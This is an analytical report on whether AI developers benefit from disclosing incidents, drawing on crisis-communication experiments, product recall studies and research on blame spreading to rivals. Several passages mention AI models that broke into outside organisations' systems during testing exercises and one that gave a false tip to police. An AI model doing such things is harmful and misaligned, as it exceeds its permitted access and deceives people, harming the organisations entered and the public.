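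Product harm and moral harm correspond roughly to competence failures and integrity failures, so a developer whose diagnostic system misses tumours could find an experiment to support either choice. Small samples may partly explain this conflict. Hegner and colleagues had about 45 people for each version of their story, and the larger experiment had only about 34 because it used eight versions. With groups that small, it is hard to detect whether an advantage is bigger for one type of failure than for another.

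Lee found that self-disclosure lost its advantage once participants were aware that the message was meant to persuade them. That could hurt a developer whose critics already dismiss its safety reports as marketing. Lee also found that people strongly attached to the brand responded better to self-disclosure than those with a weak attachment. This seems at odds with the finding that companies with bad records gain most, although people can be attached to a brand without believing that the company behaves well.

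Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, asked 286 Koreans what they thought of companies disclosing their own failures. Some who distrusted all corporations called it selfish and irresponsible. Kim and Lee then ran an experiment with 426 people, varying who broke the news, how transparently the company communicated and how well it followed up. When the company broke the news itself, participants judged it more ethical and were more willing to speak well of it. To gain credibility, however, it also had to follow up with good action. Most experiments in this field end before the company can respond to its failure, so they may miss much of what determines whether disclosure helps the company.

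In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin (2017) compared real crises that the organisation revealed with ones that somebody else revealed, using six paired cases from Western and non-Western cultures. From the organisations' messages and the public's emotions, they concluded that coming forward may not work the same way, or as powerfully, in every culture. Studying real crises avoids the artificiality of invented ones, but the cases differ in far more than who spoke first, and six are too few to isolate the effect of culture.

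An organisation can also gain trust by explaining why it confessed or how it found the problem. Earlier experiments by Nguyen and colleagues found that detailed confessions earn more credit than vague ones, but an organisation often lacks the details at first. Vaughan-Johnston, a psychologist at Cardiff University, and his colleagues therefore tested whether it helps to explain the confession rather than the failure. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted a banned donation. On a nine-point scale, trust in him averaged 3.76 when an oversight committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself. It rose to 5.63 when he added that he was confessing because he did not want to break the public's trust, and to 5.73 when he instead described how his team had found the donation. Giving both explanations did no better, with an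 average of 5.58.

The team then pooled this experiment with five others, for a total of 1,573 students. In some of these, the wrongdoer was a doctor who had failed to care properly for a patient after surgery. Each explanation still raised trust, by roughly half as much as the confession had, and slightly raised credibility, but neither made the person seem more expert. Not all six experiments had shown these benefits individually. Researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished, but the team included theirs, which makes this evidence more trustworthy than most in the field.

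An AI developer could use this approach before it understands why a model misbehaved. It could explain that its staff found a break-in by searching old test transcripts, as Anthropic's staff did in July 2026. But Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues caution that the explanation has to reflect well on whoever confesses. A company that came forward because an employee threatened to go public, or that found the fault by luck, would probably gain little from saying so.

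### What the experiments leave out

When the company in the usual experiment doesn't come forward, participants learn that an outside agency or a newspaper revealed the failure, but not whether the company knew about it. The company may have been hiding the failure, preparing to announce it, or unaware of it. Fennis and Stroebe suspect that many readers assume it was hiding something. Even so, readers with proof of deliberate concealment would presumably be angrier, so these experiments probably understate C, the damage to a company from an exposed cover-up.

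The experiments with companies also lack a group that never hears about the failure, so they can't show how disclosure compares with keeping the failure secret. Some research outside business does include such a group. Besides the mock trials, Fennis and Stroebe describe a 1992 study by Baldwin of a politician seeking re-election. Participants heard about a scandal from the politician, from a newspaper, or not at all. When the politician revealed it, they liked him and were willing to vote for him almost as much as when they heard of no scandal. This is encouraging for disclosure, but a politician who kept the secret would still have done slightly better. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion Through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, also included a group that heard nothing damaging, and Fennis and Stroebe recommend one for future research on companies.

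The missing group matters because the threshold for disclosure depends on the ratio D/C, and an experiment with two groups measures only the difference between C and D. We can see this with the computer firm that didn't apologise by treating credibility points as if they were money. If readers who had heard nothing about the fraud would have rated the firm 4 out of 7, coming forward lowered its rating by 0.71 points and exposure lowered it by 1.42, so D/C is 50%. If they would have rated it 5, the losses were 1.71 and 2.42, and D/C is 71%. The difference is 0.71 points in both cases, but a selfish company that saw a 60% chance of discovery would disclose in the first case and stay silent in the second. Proof of a deliberate cover-up would raise C and lower both thresholds, by an amount that nobody has measured here.

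Most of the companies were also invented, and participants usually rated them within minutes of reading about them. An opinion formed that recently is easier to shift than one based on years of using a product, and it may fade faster. Claeys acknowledges that she and Cauberghe measured reputation after one exposure to one fictitious company, with volunteers who were not a representative sample. Many of the other participants in this research were university students. The advantage of coming forward still appears with different failures and in several countries, but these experiments don't show how much of it would survive weeks of news coverage.

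A company can be the first to reveal a failure and still reveal it late. The experiments vary who reveals the failure, but not how long the company knew about it beforehand. Anthropic was the first to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, and the police still objected to the delay.

No experiment of this kind appears to have used the failure of an AI system. Participants have read about fraud, burns, a chemical spill, infected vegetables and an illegal donation, then rated the organisation or person responsible. They might react differently to an AI incident, because they may blame the model as well as the company, or worry that other models will do the same. Researchers would need to ask participants about rival developers and AI in general to find out whether a confession that helps one company makes people more afraid of the technology.

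## What product recalls show about early and late disclosure

Product recalls provide some of the real-world evidence that the experiments lack. Companies have had to announce that their products were dangerous, some within days and others after years of delay, and researchers can check what happened to their sales and share prices afterwards. The two most often discussed cases are Tylenol and the General Motors ignition switch. The facts only loosely support the usual accounts, in which Tylenol's maker was rewarded for openness and General Motors was punished for concealment.

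### Tylenol

In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. Before the deaths, executives had discussed what might go wrong with such a strong brand, and "nobody could come up with anything", according to Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982).

Johnson & Johnson first recalled the lot that the poisoned Tylenol pills came from, then recalled 31 million bottles. Estimates of the cost run from $100 million, in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain*, to $240 million, in EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol*. Tylenol's market share fell from 37% to 7%, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). The company presented tamper-resistant packaging 43 days after the first deaths.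 Within a year, according to the trade site Everything PR News, the brand had regained about 80% of its earlier share, which would be roughly 30% of the market.

Tylenol is a poor model for an AI developer's decision, mainly because Johnson & Johnson had no failure of its own to hide. An outsider apparently tampered with the bottles after they reached the shops. People had already died, and investigators were bound to look at what they had swallowed, so p in the earlier calculation was close to 100% from the start. Silence wasn't a real option, and the company could only choose how much to recall and how fast.

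The remedy was also unusually simple. Alan Hilburg, who advised the company, told Retro Report that the medicine worked and that "trust was lost in the packaging". Johnson & Johnson could restore trust by changing the packaging, and every customer could see the change on the shelf. The company also spent more than $100 million on a publicity campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from candour and how much from advertising. Its good name did not stop investors from selling when another poisoned capsule killed a woman in New York in 1986, and the shares lost $5.50 in a week.

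### General Motors and Toyota

General Motors (GM) is closer to the AI case, because it knew about the defect long before its customers did. The ignition switch in several of its small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and could disable the airbags. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*), engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch fell short of GM's own specification. Drivers reported sudden stalls in 2004 and 2005. GM rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, and in June 2005 it publicly acknowledged the fault but said it posed no safety concern.

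By the spring of 2012, GM staff investigating crashes, and some supervisors and lawyers, knew that the ignition switch could stop the airbags from opening. The rules gave GM five days to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, but GM took about 20 months. For about a year of that delay, dealers were still selling used cars with the switch, along with GM certificates vouching for their ignition systems. GM recalled some 700,000 vehicles in February 2014 and had extended the recall to more than two million by March.

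IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) correctly describes GM as having known about the defect for more than a decade, but the criminal charge of concealment covers only the last 20 months. Before 2012 the engineers knew that the switch moved too easily but had wrongly decided that this wasn't dangerous. That looks more like a competence failure, although the rejected key suggests that cost influenced their judgement. After the spring of 2012, GM concealed the defect. A five-day deadline could have shortened the concealment but not the period before it, because the deadline runs only from when somebody recognises a safety defect.

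At the 2015 settlement, GM acknowledged 15 deaths. Its compensation programme accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek. Neither death toll measures how many people a prompt recall in 2012 would have saved, since many of the crashes happened earlier.

GM agreed to pay $900 million and accept an independent monitor, and in return prosecutors put off the charges for three years. The cheaper key would have prevented many of the stalls and cost less than $2.6 million for the 2.6 million affected cars, so the penalty alone was more than 300 times the price of the fix. However, GM's customers seem to have punished it very little. Its US sales rose 5.3% in 2014, the year it recalled more than 30 million vehicles for this and other defects (Michigan Public, 2015). Its shares were up 14 cents at $31.27 on the morning of the settlement (Claims Journal, 2015).

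It is easy to read too much into either figure. The whole American car market was growing in 2014, and GM might have sold more without the scandal. Investors had a year and a half to anticipate a penalty, and may have feared a larger one. Still, if people had turned against GM on anything like the scale on which they abandoned Tylenol, the drop would be visible in the sales figures. One possible reason they didn't is that GM no longer sold new cars with the defective switch, so buyers could distrust the company's past conduct and still feel safe in its latest models.

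Toyota paid more than GM, and prosecutors punished it specifically for what it had said. In 2009 a family of four died in San Diego when their car accelerated out of control. Investigators traced the problem to badly fitting floor mats. In March 2014 Toyota admitted that it had misled consumers and NHTSA about unintended acceleration. It paid $1.2 billion, and an independent monitor was to oversee its public statements and its reporting of safety problems (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*). Attorney General Eric Holder complained that Toyota had made misleading statements when it should have promptly disclosed and corrected the faults (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. announces $1.2-billion Toyota settlement*, 2014). The judge who accepted the deal spoke of a "reprehensible picture of corporate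 misconduct" (Associated Press, 2014).

GM paid $300 million less than Toyota, although GM's compensation programme accepted claims for 124 deaths. Prosecutors praised GM for investigating itself quickly after February 2014 and handing over what it found, including documents it could have withheld. They didn't say how much this affected the penalty, and the two cases differ in other ways, but even very late disclosure may reduce a penalty.

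### How far share prices fall

Three famous companies are too few to show what usually happens. Economists use event studies to estimate the typical effect of an announcement on a company's share price. They estimate how the shares would have moved without the news, subtract that from how they actually moved around the announcement, and average the difference over many announcements.

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied this method to car recalls and concluded that shareholders lost about twelve times as much as the recalls directly cost. One interpretation is that the excess reflects damage to the companies' reputations. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, reexamined the same years, reclassified some of the data and excluded every recall that overlapped with another. This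 left fewer than half of the recalls, and most of the effect disappeared.

Later studies found little or no lasting loss. *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) included only major recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* hadn't hinted at in the previous year. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, examined recalls of at least 250,000 vehicles over a much longer period.

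| Study | Car recalls | Years | Days measured | Average effect on share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63 | 1975–81 | 5 before to 5 after | −2.48% |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 | 1975–81 | 5 before to 5 after | −0.31% (could be chance) |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 | Four two-year periods, 1967–83 | Day before and day of the news | −0.64% |
| Stephan | 201 | 1980–2016 | 5 before to 5 after | +0.3% (could be chance) |

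For a carmaker worth $50 billion, the top two rows imply losses of $1.24 billion and $155 million. The smaller figure is more believable because it includes a correction by Hoffer and colleagues for recalls that fall close together, where an event study can count the damage from one as damage from the other. But the correction leaves a sample of 29, which is too small to rule out a modest loss.

Bromiley and Marcus give another reason to distrust figures that cover only a day or two. In their data, shares fell 0.64% around the announcement and then rose 1.11% on the sixth and seventh trading days after it, which more than made up the loss. They weren't sure whether this was an anomaly or whether investors generally overreact to bad news and then recover. The initial fall was clear only in 1977 and 1978, when NHTSA was enforcing the rules vigorously and Chrysler was in danger of bankruptcy.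 Shares rose in about 40% of cases, so a manager who had been through three or four recalls could easily conclude that investors don't mind them.

Although the average is near zero, 26 of the 201 recalls in Stephan's sample came with share movements too large to be ordinary variation, including one of 4.4 million Toyotas for their accelerator pedals. Stephan also suggests that investors now expect recalls and have already priced them in. If leaks have led investors to think a recall is 90% likely, the share price already reflects nine-tenths of the loss, and the announcement takes off only the last tenth. If investors expected a very damaging failure, shares may therefore fall only slightly when the recall is announced. AI developers have been disclosing incidents for a much shorter time than carmakers have been recalling cars, so investors have had less chance to learn how many to expect,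 and their reactions could be larger.

Bromiley and Marcus then asked whether the prospect of a recall would stop a company from selling a defective car at all. Their example was the Ford Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank, of which Ford recalled 1.5 million in 1978. They estimated that a company in Ford's position would gain between $5.3 million and $21.0 million by leaving the tank alone and launching early, even after paying the victims' lawsuits. A recall would cost it between $33.8 million and $150.8 million. (All figures are in 1981 dollars.)

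Selling the defective car pays if the chance of a recall is below the gain divided by the cost, a threshold much like D/C for silence. The threshold ranges from 3.5%, with the smallest gain and the costliest recall, to 62%, with the largest gain and the cheapest recall. With a range that wide, a manager who wants to go ahead can easily find estimates to justify it. Bromiley and Marcus concluded that the stock market doesn't deter companies from selling defective cars unless regulators enforce the rules vigorously and a recall is very likely.

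### Early recalls and late ones

None of these averages separates companies that came forward early from those that waited. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) made that comparison for consumer product recalls overseen by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission between 1996 and 2007. In an event study, they found that share prices fell further when the company had acted proactively than when it had been more passive, whatever the type of firm or product. That seems to contradict the popular belief about cover-ups. They attribute the larger drop to investors treating a prompt recall as a sign that the problem is too serious for the company to wait.

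A made-up example shows how that could happen. Half of all defects are minor and cost the maker 10, and the other half are serious and cost 100. Companies act early on three in four of the serious defects but only one in four of the minor ones. Investors therefore expect an average cost of 77.5 when they see an early recall and 32.5 when they see a late one. Shares fall more than twice as far after early recalls, even though acting early doesn't add to the cost of any defect. The firms that lose out, at least until the facts emerge, are those that act early on a minor defect, because they look as if they have a serious one.

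Eilert and colleagues (2017) came to the opposite conclusion about cars. They studied 381 recalls that NHTSA had investigated between 1999 and 2012, and found that share prices fell further the longer a company had taken to issue the recall. Companies also took longer over more severe problems, according to the University of South Carolina, where co-author Satish Jayachandran works. He suggests that severe problems take more investigation, and that nobody wants to admit to them, which slows communication inside the company.

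If that holds generally, an early recall suggests a less severe defect, at least for cars, and investors who treat it as a sign of severity are mistaken. The larger fall after late recalls may also be partly a reaction to the worse defects rather than to the delay, unless the measure of severity captured everything investors cared about.

The two results can both be right, because investors knew different things beforehand. When a company recalls a toaster that nobody has complained about, the recall reveals the defect. When a carmaker recalls a model that NHTSA has been investigating, investors already know that something might be wrong, and a long wait suggests that the company is disorganised or evasive. An early announcement would then hurt the share price more when it breaks the news than when investors already suspect a defect. The country may also matter. Among Chinese companies, share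 prices fell more after passive recalls, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found.

The result also depends on how long researchers track share prices. *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls* (Liu, Shankar and Yun, 2017) examined 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015. It measured the immediate reaction and also long-run returns, by tracking the shares of companies with recent recalls as a portfolio. Recalls hurt long-term returns, but less so when the company had started the recall voluntarily and put effort into the remedy, according to Texas A&M (2017), which notes that this contradicts advice based on short-term prices. Investors who sell on the day of an early recall may be reacting to the defect, before they have seen how the company deals with it over the following year.

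Customers seem to respond better to prompt recalls than investors do. A study of more than 500 toy recalls between 1988 and 2007 concluded that a swift recall with restitution can limit the harm to a company and even improve customer satisfaction, according to Quality Digest's *Study Reveals What Companies Should Do to Recover from Product Recalls* (2009). An early recall can reassure customers because it is some evidence that the company will look after them, but it can also alarm investors, who want to know what the defect will cost. A fall in the share price over a few days is therefore a poor measure of lost public trust.

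Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note in a review of recall research that managers may suppress voluntary recalls because they fear looking incompetent and damaging their job prospects. *Before It's Too Late*, which combines a mathematical model with data on car recalls, finds that a manufacturer will consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, which is also when a recall could prevent the most harm. The reason is presumably that most of its sales are still ahead of it.

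Companies also wait for each other to announce recalls. Researchers including Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame found that one carmaker's recall tends to set off a cluster of recalls by its competitors, as Hagens Berman's *Auto News* reports. The first company suffers the largest stock market penalty, and the penalty for those that follow can be up to 67% smaller, according to Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together*.

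In the earlier worked example, staying silent did a company less damage on average than disclosing when the chance of discovery was below 25%. If a rival has already come forward and the damage from disclosing falls from 10 to 3.3, that threshold drops to about 8%. Many companies whose self-interest favored silence the day before would now do better to disclose. The run of disclosures that followed OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 looks similar, but the reduced damage was at most part of the reason, since OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic to search its records.

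Like the history of cover-ups, all of these studies leave out the failures that never came to light, so a finding that late recalls cost more than early ones doesn't show whether they cost more than no recall at all.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

With both product recalls and AI incidents, the maker usually sees the defect first. Chris Parker of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business made this point after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Parker argues that companies in this position need incentives to disclose and correct problems, and credible consequences if they don't. His colleague Timothy Laseter worries more about the consequences, because companies may hide problems if they think a report will automatically lead to punishment or a shutdown. GM's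 history supports Parker more than Laseter on one point, because GM ignored a five-day reporting duty for 20 months even though it faced no automatic shutdown.

When a carmaker recalls vehicles, though, it names the faulty part, lists the vehicles that contain it and offers to replace it free. An AI developer often has no single part to replace. Its model may fail only with certain instructions or when connected to certain other software, and retraining it to stop one behaviour can change others. The developer may therefore have to announce the incident well before it can promise a fix. Customers who respond well to a prompt recall may be responding largely to the free repair, so the toy and car studies probably overstate what an AI developer would gain from an early announcement alone.

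A developer that runs a model on its own servers can recall it more easily than a carmaker can recall a car, because it can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. More than 30% of drivers who receive a recall notice never have the car repaired, according to Bromiley and Marcus. Open-weight models are harder to recall than cars, because the developer can't make people delete their copies and usually has no list of who has them.

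Recalls also mainly warn people who own the product. Some of the organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 had bought nothing from the developer, so they had no reason to expect a notice and no product to return. They needed to know which of their systems the model had entered and what it had done there, information more typical of a data breach notice than a recall notice.

Thousands of products from different companies can run on a single AI model, and many of those companies don't tell users whose model it is. A Cobalt owner in 2014 could look up the car and find out whether it had the faulty ignition switch. Someone using a hospital's booking assistant or a bank's chatbot often can't tell whether a developer's announcement concerns them, and the bank may need weeks to work out whether the fault affects its use of the model. That uncertainty gives people reason to be wary of all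 such products, including those that run on a different model.

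## When people blame a whole technology for one failure

People can blame companies whose products never had the fault, because they treat one company's failure as information about others like it. A diner who hears that a burger chain served bad beef, and doesn't know where rival chains buy theirs, may avoid burger chains altogether for a while.

Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, ran three experiments on when a scandal damages beliefs about competing brands and the whole product category. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) write in *Algorithmic Transference* that Roehm and Tybout found a scandal spreads if either the company or the subject of the scandal is typical of the category. Trouble with Burger King's meat can lower opinions of Wendy's because both are typical burger chains that depend on beef. A scandal over Burger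 King's accounts would give diners much less reason to doubt Wendy's.

The large AI developers fit both conditions fairly well. Many people think of OpenAI first when they think of AI, and its rivals' models have also done things nobody asked for.

### How far people generalise from one AI

Longoni and colleagues tested whether people generalise more from an algorithm's mistake than from an official's. In one of their 13 experiments, 205 Americans read a news story about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

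Similar experiments found the same gap of about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology. The gap was no smaller among people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than human beings. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of people doing it at 4.46. In a further experiment, some participants read that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. Their rating for the next algorithm was 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person, while participants who hadn't read this gave it 5.28. If people distrusted every algorithm, the extra information should have made no difference.

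But that information nearly gave participants the right answer, and it came from a neutral source. A developer that insists its models are nothing like a disgraced rival's has an obvious motive and would probably persuade fewer people. Human oversight may be easier to demonstrate. Participants rated the risk of error at 4.30 when the second state's algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, and at 5.39 when the algorithm decided alone.

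One experiment compared three descriptions of the same mistake. Participants rated the chance of another failure at 5.14 when an algorithm had erred, 4.46 when a person had and 4.21 when a brand had. They mostly assumed people had made the brand's decisions. Blaming "AI" for a failure in a headline may therefore harm rivals more than blaming a named company.

The company itself may suffer less damage than if an employee had made the mistake. Longoni and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, in which people thought less badly of a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. If both findings hold, some of the damage moves from the company that could have prevented the failure to companies that couldn't.

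The kind of mistake probably matters too. Research described in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do, so they read too much into its failures at tasks humans find easy. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may seem less capable overall than one that misses a rare tumour, although the missed tumour matters far more.

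Miscalculating benefits is a failure of competence, but *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied deliberate wrongdoing. In its story, an office assistant intentionally downloads malicious software so that the damage will excuse its late work, and its colleagues are scolded. Other participants read about an assistant that downloads ordinary software by the usual procedure. The first experiment, with 720 Americans, compared a chatbot with a human personal assistant. In the second, with 684, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

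| Group | After normal behaviour | After wrongdoing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 (could be chance) |

These experiments show that bad behaviour by one AI lowers people's opinion of other AIs. They can show this, unlike those of Longoni and colleagues, because some participants read about no wrongdoing. The effect is fairly large. Wrongdoing raised the AI Ezal's own score by 2.79, and about 40% of that damage carried over to AIs in general. Participants who read about wrongdoing also thought that AIs deserved less moral concern (3.65, compared with 4.28 among those who didn't).

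The double standard in the title is that people held one AI's wrongdoing against all AIs but didn't hold one person's against humanity. That isn't very surprising, since everyone has met thousands of people and many have used only one or two chatbots. Human personal assistants are a fairer comparison for chatbots, and the difference between 1.19 and 0.82 could be due to chance. So it's unclear whether people generalise more from an AI than from a human in the same job. Longoni and colleagues found that people do, perhaps because their research looked at errors rather than deliberate harm.

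Manoli and colleagues asked participants about AIs, not the companies that make them, soon after they had read an invented story. Sales figures are better evidence of what happens to rival companies over months.

### What happened to rivals in real markets

In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products. Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead, and almost all came from China. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found that sales also fell sharply for manufacturers that had recalled nothing. In their 2009 working paper, they estimated that those manufacturers' Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys were about 25% below the 2005 level. Manufacturers' sales of the types of toy they had recalled fell only slightly more, by about 30%.

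A manufacturer's recall of one type of toy didn't reduce its sales of other types. Parents seem to have blamed the industry-wide practice of making toys in China more than particular companies. In a poll that October, 45% of American adults said they would avoid Chinese toys. Freedman and colleagues point out that parents may also not have known which company made which toy.

The 25% figure is uncertain, because toys go in and out of fashion and nobody knows what parents would have bought without the recalls. A general fall in spending is unlikely to explain it, since book sales held steady that year and video game sales rose by 43%. A bigger problem is that parents were reacting to a wave of recalls, which makes the result hard to apply to a single AI incident. The backlash also affected the law, as the recalls led to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008.

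Volkswagen's emissions fraud is closer to a failure at one company. In 2015, it emerged that the carmaker had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimated in *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023) that the value American buyers placed on other German manufacturers' cars fell by $2,057 on average, and that those manufacturers' annual sales fell by 34.6%. They got these figures partly by comparing German carmakers with others. If buyers who avoided German cars bought Japanese ones instead, a simple comparison would exaggerate the loss, though the demand model they also used can allow for some of this switching.

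Rivals can also gain from a failure. In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media* (2016), Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis tracked online complaints about 48 car models during a series of recalls. According to the University of Washington (2015), a Toyota recall increased complaints about Honda and Nissan, but reduced complaints about Chrysler and temporarily raised its sales and share price. Recalls of dominant models hurt smaller competitors more than recalls of smaller models hurt dominant ones.

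Shareholders lost little on average. A rival's recall took $7.3 million off an innocent company's market value over six days, or about 0.015% for a carmaker worth $50 billion. Sales may have suffered more. The American Marketing Association (2017) reports a loss of $3.8 million in monthly revenue for every 1% rise in concerns about a rival's model.

*The cloud and its silver lining* (Giannetti and Srinivasan, 2021) found the opposite for rivals from the same country. In ten years of US sales data for 124 car models, a model sold better when other companies from its country had recalled cars. Someone who wants a Japanese car and has given up on Toyota may buy a Honda. In 2010, when Toyota was recalling cars for faulty accelerators, sales of its Camry fell by 20% and the Honda Accord outsold it.

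The two results may describe different stages of the same process. Borah and Tellis followed daily complaints over 18 months, while Giannetti and Srinivasan related each month's sales to the recalls of the previous year. News of a recall could make people nervous about similar cars for a few weeks, and then those who still need a car could buy the closest substitute. Drivers are also used to recalls and may not see one as a reason to doubt other manufacturers. That would help explain why an ordinary recall at Toyota could benefit Honda while a fraud at Volkswagen hurt other German carmakers.

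Sometimes rivals neither gain nor lose much. Mackalski and Belisle report in *Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall* that Land O'Lakes' 2003 butter recall didn't hurt competing brands but briefly hurt shops' own-label butter. One possible reason is that shoppers didn't know who made the own-label butter, much as a bank's customers may not know who made its chatbot.

An AI developer can hope to gain customers from a rival's failure only if people see it as a different kind of company from that rival, as American buyers saw Chrysler. If people see all chatbots as alike, those who leave one may go back to search engines or ask a colleague instead of switching to another chatbot.

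Denying that it has the same problem can help a rival if customers already suspect it does, but if they don't, the denial may give them the idea. Borah advises rivals to keep quiet, wait, and work on setting themselves apart before the next recall. Giannetti and Srinivasan found that the gain from other companies' recalls was smaller for cars with more advertising, and suggest that buyers see such advertising as opportunistic.

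Another reason for AI developers to be careful with denials is that the denials may be wrong. Even Anthropic's search of its own records missed a break-in. A developer that declared itself free of such incidents in July 2026 might have had to retract that claim by September.

### Whether a cover-up spreads the blame or contains it

If the company at fault also hid the failure, the blame could spread further, because an exposed cover-up gives people a reason to suspect that any other company reporting no failures is hiding them too.

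In a made-up example, people believe that one in five AI developers has had a serious incident this year and that nine in ten of those would disclose it. Developers with no incident say nothing, so people see about a 2% chance that a silent developer is hiding one. Then another company's cover-up comes out, and people decide that only half of the developers with an incident would disclose it. They now see an 11% chance that the silent developer is hiding an incident, even though they think incidents are no more common than before.

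If the other company had disclosed its incident honestly, people might have concluded that three in ten developers had had one, but they would have had no reason to doubt that developers disclose their incidents. Suspicion of the silent developer would then have risen only to 4%, compared with 18% if the cover-up changes both beliefs.

The opposing argument is that a cover-up focuses blame on one dishonest company. The example assumes that people treat the company as typical. If they decide instead that its managers are unusually dishonest, they infer little about other companies. A model's misbehaviour can look like a property of the technology, whereas executives choose to hide it. People in the brand experiment generalised less from decisions they attributed to humans. Honest rivals can also contrast themselves with the dishonest company. Waymo kept growing after its rival Cruise filed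 a false report about a crash, which fits this argument, though one case can't establish it.

Researchers haven't tested the two arguments directly. None of the spillover studies compared a failure a company had hidden with the same failure disclosed. The experiments on stealing thunder varied who broke the news, but they measured opinions of the organisation or person responsible, not of its rivals. The AI experiments compared AI with humans, or good behaviour with bad, and none involved a company hiding anything.

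Volkswagen is the closest case to a test, because its failure was itself a deception. If Bachmann and colleagues are right about the losses at other German carmakers, blame for dishonesty can spread beyond the dishonest company. But the case can't show that the dishonesty made the spillover larger, because there is no honest version of it for comparison. Buyers may have suspected other German companies of cheating too, or they may just have lost interest in German diesels.

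Whether people blame AI as a whole for one company's cover-up probably depends on whether hiding failures looks normal for the industry. Roehm and Tybout identified the same condition for the fault itself. A company caught hiding an incident looks like an exception when its rivals regularly publish theirs, but hiding starts to look normal once a second or third company is caught. The public had evidence for both views in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed several incidents but Google kept quiet about its own.

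A cover-up could also move blame from the technology to the people who run it. Someone who reads that a model broke into a hospital may worry about AI, but if they learn that the developer hid the break-in, they may worry more about AI companies. Better models would address the worry about AI but not the distrust of the companies.

Rivals' interests depend heavily on which argument is right. In the earlier worked example, the rest of the industry lost 100 after a disclosure that frightened people about AI and 200 after an exposed cover-up. If a cover-up keeps the blame on the company responsible, the 200 might be only 60. With that company's own losses of 10 and 40 included, the whole industry would lose 110 after a disclosure and 100 after an exposed cover-up. The industry would then lose less through silence, even if discovery were certain. These totals leave out the people a warning would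 protect, which is an argument against letting the industry decide what to disclose.

### Judging the risk beforehand

A developer or regulator can't measure spillover before an incident becomes public, but several questions help to predict it.

| Question | More spillover | Less spillover | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could rivals have the same fault? | They share a supplier or a practice | The fault is peculiar to one product | Roehm and Tybout; Freedman and colleagues |
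| How prominent is the company? | It is typical or dominant | It is small or unusual | Roehm and Tybout; University of Washington |
| Do people see the products as alike? | They think of them all as "AI" | They know how the products differ | Longoni and colleagues |
| Who seems to have made the mistake? | An AI acting alone | A person, or a named company | Longoni and colleagues |
| Would a person find the task easy? | Yes | No | Marginal Revolution |
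| Do rivals disclose their own incidents? | Rarely, so a cover-up looks normal | Often, so a cover-up looks exceptional | Argument only |

Whether rivals could have the same fault deserves the most weight, because both experiments and the toy market provide evidence that it matters. The effect of a company's prominence is less clear, since a dominant company also has more customers to lose to its rivals. Rivals' own disclosures are relevant only if the company has hidden something.

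By these signs, the break-ins during the testing firm Irregular's exercises carried a high risk of spillover. Four of the best-known developers had used the same tester and had the same problem, and in each case the model had acted by itself. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to judge. It came from an exercise Anthropic had designed, so people had less reason to suspect other developers, but a headline about an AI misleading the police in a murder case can make people worry about AI in general.

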